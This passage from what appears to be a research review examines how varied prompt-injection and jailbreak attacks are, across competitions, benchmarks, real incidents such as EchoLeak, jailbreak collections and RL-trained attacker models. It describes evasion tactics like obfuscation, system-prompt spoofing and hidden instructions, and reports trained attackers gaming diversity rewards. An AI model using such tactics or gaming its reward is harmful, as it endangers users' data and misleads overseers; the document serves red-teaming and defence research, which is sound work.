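The people who wrote the two sets probably knew many of the same tricks, so much of the difference likely comes from what they were attacking. A benchmark template usually only has to make a model follow an instruction, but a competitor in LLMail-Inject often had to get past a detector as well. Encoding or translating the request is an obvious way to try to do that.

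The target model seems to matter too. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that direct instructions worked on Phi-3, one of the competition's two models, while the other, GPT-4o-mini, required text that appeared to continue the user's task. They also note that the Agent Red Teaming challenge had no external defences. Imitating system prompts was also common there, but obfuscation is not among the three styles its organisers singled out as common. Structural spoofing may therefore be popular against agents in general, while obfuscation is largely a response to detectors.

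If that is right, attacks can cluster on a style because the defence makes that style worthwhile, even when the attackers know many others. The jailbreak collections described below show that people think of role-play very often, but someone who collected only the LLMail-Inject texts might conclude that they rarely do.

The difference could also have other explanations. Removing exact duplicates leaves near-duplicates, so a few teams that sent thousands of variations on an encoded email could account for much of the obfuscation. The 4,000 competition texts were also sampled from only about half of the first phase's texts, including every text that triggered the email tool. Texts that triggered the tool are therefore about twice as common in the sample as in the whole phase, and the percentages describe neither all attempts nor only successes.

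The competition's public data record each text's target model and defence, so they allow a more direct test of this explanation. If detectors cause obfuscation, it should be more common in texts aimed at a detector than in texts aimed at the same model with a different kind of defence, even when each team counts only once. Damianakis and Psounis pooled all the defences, so their results don't test this.

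### Few classes in each benchmark

The benchmarks researchers often use to test agent defences are narrower than the combined figures suggest. InjecAgent and ASB use two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn use four, counting a class if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. None of the four has any templates with scenario framing. A defence that does well on one of these benchmarks has been tested on only two to four classes, and may or may not handle the rest.

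The audit by Iyer and colleagues also finds gaps, using a different scheme. It sorts attacks into a grid of four targets and six techniques and checks which of the 24 cells three benchmarks cover. HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots produce harmful content, covers at most four cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two, both under one technique called "indirect injection". PIAtlas uses that term for how an attack is delivered, and AgentDojo's templates fall into four of its classes. AgentDojo can therefore look like one technique or four classes, depending on whether the scheme separates style from delivery.

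Each benchmark also has its own wording, which kept templates with identical techniques but different sources in separate embedding groups. Within a benchmark, two templates landed in the same group 98% of the time if their techniques were identical and 39% of the time if they differed. Damianakis and Psounis also grouped the templates by benchmark alone. This matched the style labels slightly better than an ordinary embedding did, with a score of 0.40 compared with 0.36.

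Each benchmark is the work of one research team, and its templates repeat that team's choices, sometimes with a program filling in the details. For a study of how people attack models, the 4,663 templates are therefore closer to 13 observations than to thousands. Geva and colleagues found a similar problem in datasets written by crowdworkers, where a few prolific writers left habits that a model could learn.

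### Attacks outside benchmarks and competitions

Damianakis and Psounis also applied the classes to thirteen prompt injections against real products, disclosed between August 2024 and April 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, and five used structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion appeared in two attacks each, and obfuscation in one. None needed more than three classes. Leaving aside documented variants, four attacks used one class, six used two and three used three.

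The best-known example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. The attacker's email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so a filter for injections missed it. The email presented its instructions as routine steps and gave compliance as a reason not to mention the email. An attack on Perplexity's Comet browser was even simpler in style. It used a plain instruction in a Reddit post, hidden from human readers behind a spoiler tag.

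Many of the incidents were clever in how the text reached the model or how the data got out, rather than in the style of the text. EchoLeak worked without the user clicking anything, because the assistant retrieved the email by itself and an image link in its reply sent the data out. An attacker doesn't need to invent a character or a cipher if the product will follow a plain instruction from a web page.

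The incidents are poor evidence about the range of styles people can think of. There are only thirteen, and security researchers found them. Researchers need just one working demonstration to report a flaw, so they have little reason to look for a second style. The incidents also involve products connected to tools, where a good delivery route is especially useful. They are still evidence against the idea that serious attacks require elaborate texts.

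Injections on ordinary web pages appear to be more repetitive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000 of them. Most came from a fairly small set of templates with recurring wording, and the rest were rare variants. This is the clearest case of clustering among attacks that nobody had asked for. But one person or company can put the same text on thousands of pages, so the result doesn't show how many people had the same idea.

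### Jailbreak prompts

The largest studies of unsolicited attacks concern jailbreaks, texts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Most target chatbots without tools, and PIAtlas leaves out collections devoted to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are still useful here because they show what people write when no competition sets the task.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They measured how many characters must change to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the network into 131 communities. Eleven communities had nine or more prompts, and the other 120 had fewer.

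Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, which comes to roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection.

Like the near-duplicate searches in the competitions, this method finds texts derived from one another rather than texts that share a trick. Among the larger communities, one is built on a character called DAN, who can "do anything now", another on a declared developer mode, a third on a pair of characters who always disagree, and a fourth on a virtual machine in a fictional world. In PIAtlas, all four would count as scenario framing, sometimes along with other classes. Damianakis and Psounis did not label this collection, but they judge that each of its communities falls within their six classes.

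In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other institutions looked for tactics instead of similar texts. Their source was two large collections of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything:

1. They selected prompts from conversations that a moderation tool had flagged as harmful, and kept those that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. This left 16,854.
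2. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics by hand.
3. GPT-4 searched every prompt for those tactics and any new ones, and wrote a definition of each new tactic. It recorded 105,438 uses, or about six per prompt.
4. An embedding model compared the definitions, and the researchers merged those that were similar enough.

The procedure produced 5,688 clusters of tactics, and the 20 most common made up only a small fraction of all uses. The number of clusters may partly reflect how finely the procedure divides tactics, so it is weaker evidence that people's attacks are extremely varied than it first appears. The procedure also found 510 clusters in a separate collection of 666 DAN-style jailbreaks, nearly four times the number of communities that Shen and colleagues found in about twice as many prompts.

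But 5,688 is much too high as a count of attack styles. The published examples include separate clusters for inventing a fictional scenario, playing a character who breaks rules, and giving the model several identities. PIAtlas would put all three under scenario framing, though not necessarily under the same technique. Other clusters, such as having the model play a sexual character, depend partly on the attacker's goal.

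GPT-4's wording probably inflates the number further. The two sources had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters when counted separately, or 6,429 in total, but 5,688 when combined, so only about 740 clusters seem to occur in both. It seems more likely that GPT-4 often described one trick in several ways and the embedding model failed to match some of the descriptions, though users of the two services may have had mostly different tricks. If GPT-4's wording is the cause, analysing more conversations would keep adding clusters even if people had stopped inventing tactics.

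PIAtlas has the opposite problem, since texts assigned the same classes can still differ a good deal. Its 4,663 benchmark templates fall into 41 combinations of the six classes, but 631 combinations of classes and techniques. The second count is uncertain because the model and the human labeller often disagreed about a text's exact techniques.

The kinds of tactic are more informative than the number of clusters. Role-play, fictional characters and coded language are among the most common themes in *WildTeaming at Scale*, and the large communities in *Do Anything Now* also rely heavily on characters and invented modes. Only about 4% of the texts in LLMail-Inject used scenario framing. A jailbreaker can use a fictional setting as a pretext for text that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to write. Such a pretext is less obviously useful to someone who wants an assistant to send an ordinary email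 without triggering a detector.

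## How instructions, prizes and shared knowledge shape what people try

Organisers tell attackers what to look for and decide which attacks earn money, and many attackers already know the same tricks. If the attacks from an exercise cluster, the cause may be the exercise rather than a lack of imagination. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) make this argument about red teaming in general in *STAR*. They suggest that open-ended tasks, though meant to encourage exploration, let people gravitate towards familiar or easy weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identified harms make this worse. They give this as a reason for using their own method and did not test it directly.

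### Instructions in past exercises

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the instructions from 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. It lists 13 ways the instructions or set-up differed, including length, examples, definitions of harm, time limits and pay. Human attackers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and their pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts.

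Some organisers restricted style directly. Meta asked crowdworkers to make a chatbot use offensive language without using clearly offensive words themselves, in messages of at most 30 words. That limit ruled out long imitations of a system prompt. In another exercise, attacks that took more than a set number of conversational turns earned no points, which discouraged slow persuasion. Anthropic instead encouraged its crowdworkers to be creative and gave them four example topics, and researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, handed out hint cards with attack strategies.

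Feffer and colleagues point out that two exercises can test the same system for the same kind of harm and share almost none of these properties. A difference in style between two collections of attacks is therefore weak evidence that their writers differ. The review doesn't show how much the instructions mattered, though, because it compares the instructions but not the resulting attacks.

In a 1957 psychology experiment that Feffer and colleagues cite, telling people to be creative made their answers more creative, but later researchers found that the effect varies with the task and the rest of the instructions. Anthropic's encouragement may have produced more varied attacks. But it came with example topics, and people writing ordinary datasets often copied the examples in their instructions.

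### Varying the instructions for a simulated attacker

Feffer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which language models, rather than people, wrote the attacks. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people and had a model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For each of the 45 versions, the same model wrote 100 attack prompts and refined them automatically against five chat models. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts remained, and about 17% of them succeeded.

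| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate (share of attempts) |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, but together they explained only about 6% of the variation in success. Adding the original template, the kind of harm and the target model raised this to 10%. A typical difference between target models changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, compared with 1.24 for the kind of harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target, but this depends heavily on which targets they chose. When they added a better-defended proprietary model as a sixth target,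 the factor for target models rose to about 5.7, calculated from the variance they report.

The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain. Only the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute templates had examples, so the effect of examples is hard to separate from the many other differences between those two templates and the other three. The same is true of definitions. Feffer and colleagues set the levels of detail themselves, but these also changed the subject of the attack. For harm to people's autonomy, the broad version covered any loss of control over one's decisions, the narrower one was about copyright, and the most specific one asked for a long passage from a particular novel.

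Feffer and colleagues' main findings only partly held up when they repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, although they report that the findings did hold up. When that model was the attacker, examples and definitions had a significant effect only after the researchers removed the term that allowed for other differences between templates. When it was the only target, instruction length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no significant effect.

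The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were. Examples could help an attacker succeed while making its attacks more alike. A broad instruction could also raise the success rate by letting the attacker choose easier requests.

Feffer and colleagues print sample attacks to illustrate how the content changed. The sample from short instructions makes its request fairly directly, while the one from long instructions first gives a justification. But all three samples, including one from medium-length instructions, give the target a professional role and tell it to begin its reply with the same words. Three samples are weak evidence, but the model's habits or the refinement method may have affected style more than the instructions did.

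### What the prizes reward

The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge had five kinds of prize. Gray Swan's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, says they reward a variety of skill levels and "exploit styles", but none of the prizes for attacks depended on style. Nobody has measured how these rules affected the variety of attacks, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Prize | Total | What earned it | Likely effect on variety |
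|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for total breaks (successful attacks) | $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and scenario, with ties decided by speed | More targets, with little reason to attack any of them in a second way |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal payment for every break | Reuse of whatever works |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Being first to break one model on every scenario in a weekly wave | Familiar tricks first, because they are quick to try |
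| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that an agent wrongly refuses | More varied harmless requests |
| New users | $5,000 | A first successful break | More people, and perhaps more styles |

About 91% of the prize money therefore depended on the number or speed of successes. Gray Swan required variety only for over-refusals, where each person's entries had to be "meaningfully distinct".

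Gray Swan reported that the top five competitors in the final ranking each had 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. Since 924 is 44 scenarios times 21 models, they had probably broken every combination that counted, at a pace of about 31 breaks a day for 30 days. Anyone working that fast would surely try a successful template on the next target before inventing something new. But reuse must have had limits, because *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and model.

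Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used different rules for a contest in which more than 500 participants wrote indirect prompt injections against agents with and without defences. The shortest successful prompt in each challenge won $200, and a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Each success also scored 5,000 points minus the prompt's length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the top scorers won prizes of $250 to $8,000. Nasr and colleagues wanted these rules to encourage innovation.

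The two rules create different incentives. Cutting a prompt from 200 tokens to 100 raises its score only from 4,800 to 4,900. If scores from different challenges add up, a competitor gains far more by solving another challenge than by shortening an old solution. Among attacks that work, the $200 prize depends only on length.

A prize for brevity probably favours bare orders and short false claims over invented conversations or elaborate fictional worlds. It also gives people a reason to continue after their first success, which the rules of the 2025 challenge did not. This could reduce variety if people delete words from a prompt that already works, producing near-duplicates, or increase it if they need a new idea to make the prompt much shorter.

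Gray Swan has also tried rewarding unusual attacks. For a small contest at the hacking conference DEF CON 33, it offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that judges found most interesting. Such prizes give people a reason to avoid the obvious trick, though judges may prefer funny or elaborate attacks to ones that reveal a new weakness. In Gray Swan's weekly Proving Ground contests, participants earn skill labels for the behaviours they attempt. The labels encourage people to try more behaviours, but someone could earn all of them with one style of attack.

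Comparing these contests can't show what effect the prizes had, because the targets, participants and scenarios also differed. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned question writers to groups, but those who faced a model also got a bonus for fooling it, so the results don't separate the effect of the money from the effect of seeing the model's answers.

### Tricks that people already know

People may also write similar attacks because they have read about the same ones. Gray Swan banned competitors from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the 2025 challenge ended, which should have limited copying during the contest. Afterwards, Gray Swan published an interview with one of the five people who tied at 924 breaks, calling it a "master-class" in attacking agents. The research paper also included examples of the most common strategies. Entrants in later contests could learn from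 both, so similar styles in successive contests may not be independent discoveries.

A known trick is especially valuable when it works on several models. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks transfer to other models. At those rates, someone who broke one of 22 models and tried the same text on the other 21 could expect roughly three to ten more successes. Under the rules of the 2025 challenge, each would have counted as much as a success with an original attack. The challenge's results also suggest that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, which makes it worth trying an old trick on a new version.

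The organisers of both Gray Swan competitions hid the models' names. This made it harder to look up tricks for a particular model, and may have led participants to start with general ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which might make attacks seem more transferable than they otherwise would.

Successes in that competition rose faster after people found widely useful templates. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the reuse of effective strategies may also explain why successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign and Qwen3 VL rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. But one prolific competitor with a good template could produce the same rise, so it needn't mean that many people shared a trick. New scenarios in the second wave might also have made some models easier to attack for a while.

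People who have never read each other's work can also write similar attacks. If a model is unusually willing to obey text that looks like a system prompt, people who see its responses may each discover this by trial and error. The leading LLMail-Inject teams that imitated the markers between parts of the input could have learned to do so from the same articles or by testing the model.

The best evidence that tricks spread between people is still the succession of "viral" strategies in the online game Tensor Trust. Researchers could look for the same pattern elsewhere by recording when each person first used a style. If many people first used it soon after someone published an example, that would suggest copying. First uses scattered across the contest would be more consistent with independent discovery.

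People don't necessarily change their usual methods when they face a new defence. For defences that only add instructions to the model's prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without them. This finding covers both human and automated attacks, and is compatible with the heavy use of obfuscation in LLMail-Inject, where attackers often had to get past a detector.

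### Assigning people different things to attack

Organisers can also spread effort by giving people different assignments. Weidinger and colleagues did this in January 2024 with 225 people, who held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot that had no tools. A program filled in the instructions for each conversation with random values. These specified:

- a safety rule to make the chatbot break
- a low, medium or high level of adversariality
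- a use case, such as searching for information or entertainment
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group

People chose their own topic within the assignment but had to commit to it before starting. For each demographic group, members of that group made half the attacks, on the theory that they would know the relevant stereotypes better. Weidinger and colleagues paid everyone for their time, so nobody had a financial reason to repeat a quick success.

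To see whether this worked, STAR compared its conversations with two earlier red-teaming datasets, one from Anthropic and one from a DEF CON event. It turned similarly sized samples into embeddings, projected these onto a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into 20 clusters. Based on a visual inspection of the map, the paper concluded that its conversations had good coverage and little clustering compared with the other datasets.

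The numbers of conversations in each cluster suggest otherwise. The table uses the same effective number as for styles, calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | Effective number of clusters (out of 20) | Share in the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 9.8 | 42% |
| Anthropic | 10.7 | 37% |
| DEF CON | 12.7 | 30% |

By this measure, STAR was the least evenly spread of the three. Its two largest clusters were about gender stereotypes and racism, which the instructions had asked for. Random assignment seems to have steered people towards the intended subjects, but there is no sign that it made the collection more varied overall. STAR may still have covered its intended subjects more evenly than an open-ended exercise would have, but clusters that mix all subjects can't show whether it did.

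The three exercises also used different people, target models and dates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. The clusters reflect subject as well as style, and people can use the same style on many subjects. STAR's participants were told how adversarial to be, but their assignments otherwise covered goals and settings rather than style.

Dziemian and colleagues spread people across models more simply, by giving the models random names for each participant and listing them alphabetically, so the model selected by default was effectively random. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. The random order probably helped keep people from crowding onto one famous model, although there was no comparison group with a fixed order. The number of attempts still varied; for example, Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600.

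KAIST's hint cards come closer to assigning styles, but people used them only if they got stuck. The Texas team that won the reading-comprehension contest went further by dividing its list of strategies among its members. Researchers similarly give each automated attacker a different persona.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different instructions or prize rules for attacking the same AI agent, then measured how varied their attacks were. Such an experiment could use three groups. The first would get open-ended instructions and a payment for each success. The second would get the same instructions but be paid only for succeeding in a style they hadn't used before. In the third, each person would be assigned a style to try and paid for each success at the same rate as the first group. Half of each group could also see example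 attacks, to test whether examples narrow what people write.

Existing studies each use part of this design. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people, but only to work with or without a model. Parmar and colleagues varied the examples, but got only ten responses. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions given to a language model. Weidinger and colleagues randomised the details of people's assignments, but had no group without an assignment.

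The group with assigned styles would attempt more styles almost by definition, so the researchers should count the styles in equal-sized samples of successful attacks from each group, and note any that weren't on their list. They would also need to keep the failed attempts, to tell whether a missing style had failed or nobody had tried it. Most importantly, they would need many participants as well as many attacks. If a few dozen people made most of the attempts, as in the competition on 13 models, and many of them landed in one group by chance, their habits could easily be mistaken for an effect of the instructions.

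## Automated attackers trained to succeed

Automated attackers are a cleaner test than public contests of how rewarding success affects the variety of attacks. Their developers choose the reward and can record every attack, while contest organisers can't rerun a contest with the same people and different prizes. Automated attackers are usually rewarded for success, much as the largest contests pay for each success, although a language model may not respond to such a reward as a person would.

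Developers train these attackers by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. One cycle goes like this:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as getting a home assistant to unlock a door, and writes several attacks, often 8 or 16.
2. The target model responds to each attack.
3. A judge, which can be a program or another language model, decides which attacks succeeded.
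4. An algorithm adjusts the attacking model so that it becomes more likely to write the successful attacks and less likely to write the failed ones.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attack by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all the attacks written for the same goal, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same score whether they are copies of one attack or four different ideas. If all 16 succeed, they all score zero, so training does not push an attacker that always succeeds with one trick to try another.

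Small differences between styles can then grow. Suppose an attacker starts by using two styles equally often: style A, which succeeds 30% of the time, and style B, which succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each update makes a style's share of attacks in the next round equal to its share of successes in the last one.

| Updates | Share of style A | Overall success rate (share of attempts) | Effective number of styles |
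|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 26% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 27% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 88% | 29% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 1.1 |

Style B works two-thirds as often as style A, yet after ten updates it has almost disappeared. The attacker's overall success rate has risen by only five percentage points. Even if both styles worked equally well, one could still come to dominate by chance, because nothing in the reward would restore the balance.

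In real training, unlike in this example, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows the process. The problem also occurs outside attacks. *Rewarding the Rare*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues, describes how models trained on reasoning problems settle too early on a few patterns of reasoning. This makes the first answer more likely to be right but limits the benefit of trying several times.

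### Collapse onto crime novels

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models at Microsoft to make chatbots produce harmful content. After 200 training steps, an attacker with 14 billion parameters succeeded on 84% of test goals against GPT-4.1. It almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making the attacker's choice of words less predictable. The first rewarded unpredictability in the first few words, where an attack's strategy tends to be set. The average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell to 73%. The attacker also wrote about documentaries, training courses and security consultancies. They regard these as surface changes to one strategy, a harmless fictional or professional setting, though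 a more detailed list of styles might count them as several. The second method left the success rate and embedding distance unchanged, and the attacker still used crime novels.

Some of the sameness may have come from the set-up, since the attacker worked from instructions describing a strategy and earned part of its reward for following them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that varying those instructions might help, but they didn't try it.

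### Attack diversity retention

Tava repeated the experiment in November 2026 without either complication. The attacker again had 14 billion parameters. It received no descriptions of strategies, and its reward depended only on success. In each of three runs, it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests before every update. After every second update, Tava retrained the defender, a smaller chatbot, to refuse attacks that had worked.

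To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals and calculated the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same goal. Attack diversity retention is the sum of these means for the trained attacker divided by the sum for the untrained one:

retention = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

A value of 1 means training left the spread unchanged. In the second run, for example, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last regular checkpoint, so retention was 0.60.

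In the final checks, after 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attacker's first attempt against the original defender succeeded on 85%, 58% and 77% of goals, up from 4%, 0% and 0%. By the last regular checkpoint, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on every goal in every run, so success rates alone would not have revealed a problem.

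Retention rose before it declined, reaching 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second, so those attackers initially became more varied. Early training may have moved them away from their default way of writing before they settled on a new one. A developer who stopped at that point would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

Tava's choice of when to stop also depended on the data. Tava stopped partly because of the budget, but made the decision after the results at update 22 showed all three runs clearly below 0.75, the threshold for a meaningful loss. This makes the final figures and their confidence intervals look somewhat more certain than they are. It is unlikely to explain the decline itself, because retention fell as updates increased in every run, with rank correlations of about −0.9.

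Longer attacks explain part of the drop. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Length therefore accounts for about a fifth of the drop, although the comparison is rough because most later attacks fell into a single, open-ended length band.

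### Fewer styles or more similar texts?

Tava also labelled the successful attacks with seven families of style. The table pools the three runs.

| Style family | First three batches | Last three batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or a hypothetical situation | 14% | 63% |
| Asking for the content in another format | 53% | 16% |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 17% | 8% |
| A harmless-looking backstory | 10% | 11% |
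| Three others combined | 5% | 2% |
| Effective number of styles | 3.8 | 3.0 |

These labels show much less narrowing than the embeddings. The most common style's share rose only from 53% to 63% during training, and the most common style at the end was different from the one at the start.

The runs differed a good deal. By the last update, 79% of the first run's successes used fiction or a hypothetical situation, while the third run still had four common families, with shares of 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Yet the two runs had almost the same retention at that point, at 0.64 and 0.62.

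One possible explanation is that retention compares only attacks on the same goal. An attacker that always used fiction for one goal and a backstory for another would have low retention even though it used both styles. The wording could also have become more similar within each style. The share of near-duplicates rose from 0–4.5% to 13–21%. However, the labels are rough, because a program chose the nearest of seven short descriptions using the same embedding model that measured retention, and nobody checked its choices by hand.

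### A defender that doesn't change

A retrained defender might cause narrowing by blocking all but a few attacks. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by comparing a run with a changing defender to a run with a fixed one. After 12 updates, retention was 0.891 with the changing defender and 0.496 with the fixed one. Changing the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

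The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind. In the three earlier runs, which used the same set-up as the changing-defender run, retention had dipped below 0.75 by update 12, so the 0.891 may be unusually high. Still, the direction of the gap matches the 20-round experiment with human writers, who repeated themselves most when they faced a fixed model.

The records also show how the narrowing could build on itself. From the first update onward, successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded than if that match had failed. Attacks that began with the most common four words also succeeded more often than others, by 5 to 16 points. An attacker rewarded only for success would therefore probably move towards attacks like its earlier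 successes. Tava considers this the most likely cause but points out that confirming it would require changing the reward and seeing whether the narrowing stops.

### Rewards for variety that attackers gamed

An obvious remedy is to reward variety as well as success. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* with RL-Hammer, a method for training attackers against agents that use tools. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model, rewrote harmful requests so that an agent would obey them when they appeared in a tool's output. RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of test scenarios against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. To reach these rates, Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, because that penalty had been limiting the attacker's success.

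Each trained attacker tended to use one pattern for every goal. One attacker put the same sentences before and after each request and left the request unchanged. Wen and colleagues note that someone could discard the attacker and reuse those sentences.

They then added rewards for making attacks less alike by various measures. In the table, lower similarity scores mean more variety, and the success rate is the share of scenarios where attacks succeeded.

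| Added reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity judged by a language model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Less word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Lower embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Lower similarity according to the judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Less word overlap and lower embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

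Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found that they shared the same underlying strategy, although, judging by these scores, the attacks had become more varied with almost no loss of success. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap had changed capital letters and swapped words. The attacker rewarded for low embedding similarity had put an irrelevant question before an otherwise unchanged attack.

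Some results suggest that the similarity scores may be misleading. Reducing word overlap almost to zero made the embeddings slightly more similar. The harmful requests without any attack text had an embedding similarity of 0.27. The attacker with both rewards scored 0.18, so its attacks appeared more varied than the unrelated requests they contained. The language-model judge was not a reliable check either, since its similarity score fell to 0.01 for the attacker that added irrelevant questions.

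Wen and colleagues based their conclusion on reading examples and didn't count styles. Their results are still a strong reason to distrust an embedding score once an attacker has trained on it. Embeddings are already a weak measure of style, and training makes the problem worse by searching for ways to raise the score without changing the attack.

Rewards tied to strategy may be harder to game. *CoFiBreak* (2026) also reports attackers that succeed often but produce near-duplicate attacks. Its reward, based on strategy labels, led to 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) instead learns features of strategies from earlier attacks. A score for how well a fixed set of these features explains new attacks rose from 0.80 to 0.86 without a variety reward and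 fell from 0.78 to 0.66 with one. The attackers were again trained on a measure closely related to the one used to evaluate them, so these gains need checking with independent labels.

### GPT-Red and many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 to find prompt injections. Building it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models. GPT-Red can try drafts on a defender, read the response and revise before it submits a final attack. It earns a reward if that attack succeeds within the rules. Its targets change during self-play because the defenders train at the same time, earning rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their own tasks.

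In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. The researchers also found that attackers trained against defenders that didn't learn were more prone to collapse and did worse against unfamiliar models. That agrees with Tava's result for a fixed defender.

Training against many defenders helped, especially when they were resistant to different kinds of attack. If some defenders block a trick, the attacker gets more reward by finding each defender's weaknesses. In the two-style example, suppose a second defender blocks style A completely but remains vulnerable to style B. An attacker that can tell the two defenders apart then does better by keeping both styles.

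As a demonstration, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often worked on only some defenders, which the researchers take as a sign of diverse strategies. This is good evidence that the attacker adapted to its targets, but weaker evidence that its attacks varied in style. Two attacks that both imitate a system notice could work on different models because of small differences in wording. Repeat tests of human attacks have also shown that a success can be partly luck.

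The evidence that the final GPT-Red's attacks vary comes from reading them. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity even within one scenario, but they don't count the styles. The appendix contains eight attacks chosen at random. At least three include text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, and others pose as an evaluation notice, an automation template or a message about a failed software check. These ideas differ, but they would all probably count as structural spoofing under PIAtlas's six-class scheme. GPT-Red usually had to place its attack inside a tool's output or a file, which may explain much of this overlap.

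GPT-Red's attacks also changed during training. They began as plain orders to ignore earlier instructions, and imitation reasoning appeared once the defenders had learned to resist simpler attacks. The whole training run may therefore contain more styles than the attacker uses at any one time, as with the "viral" strategies in Tensor Trust.

### An attacker that was told which disguise to use

The best counter-evidence comes from an April 2026 NVIDIA paper, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker to pursue many kinds of goal, including insults, threats and false antivirus alarms. They trained versions against three target models and measured the embedding similarity of successful attacks on the same goal.

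On average, the best trained attackers' successes were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, even though training had raised the success rate on familiar kinds of goal from 34% to 85% for the best version. Among the trained attackers, those that succeeded more often also produced more varied successes. One would expect the opposite if rewarding success always reduced variety.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference from Tava's result. Before training, a larger model produced specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, such as claiming that it was for research. Every instruction to the attacker named one example and one disguise. This attacker received a new suggestion each time and often followed it, whereas Tava's had to choose its own strategy and could keep using the same one.

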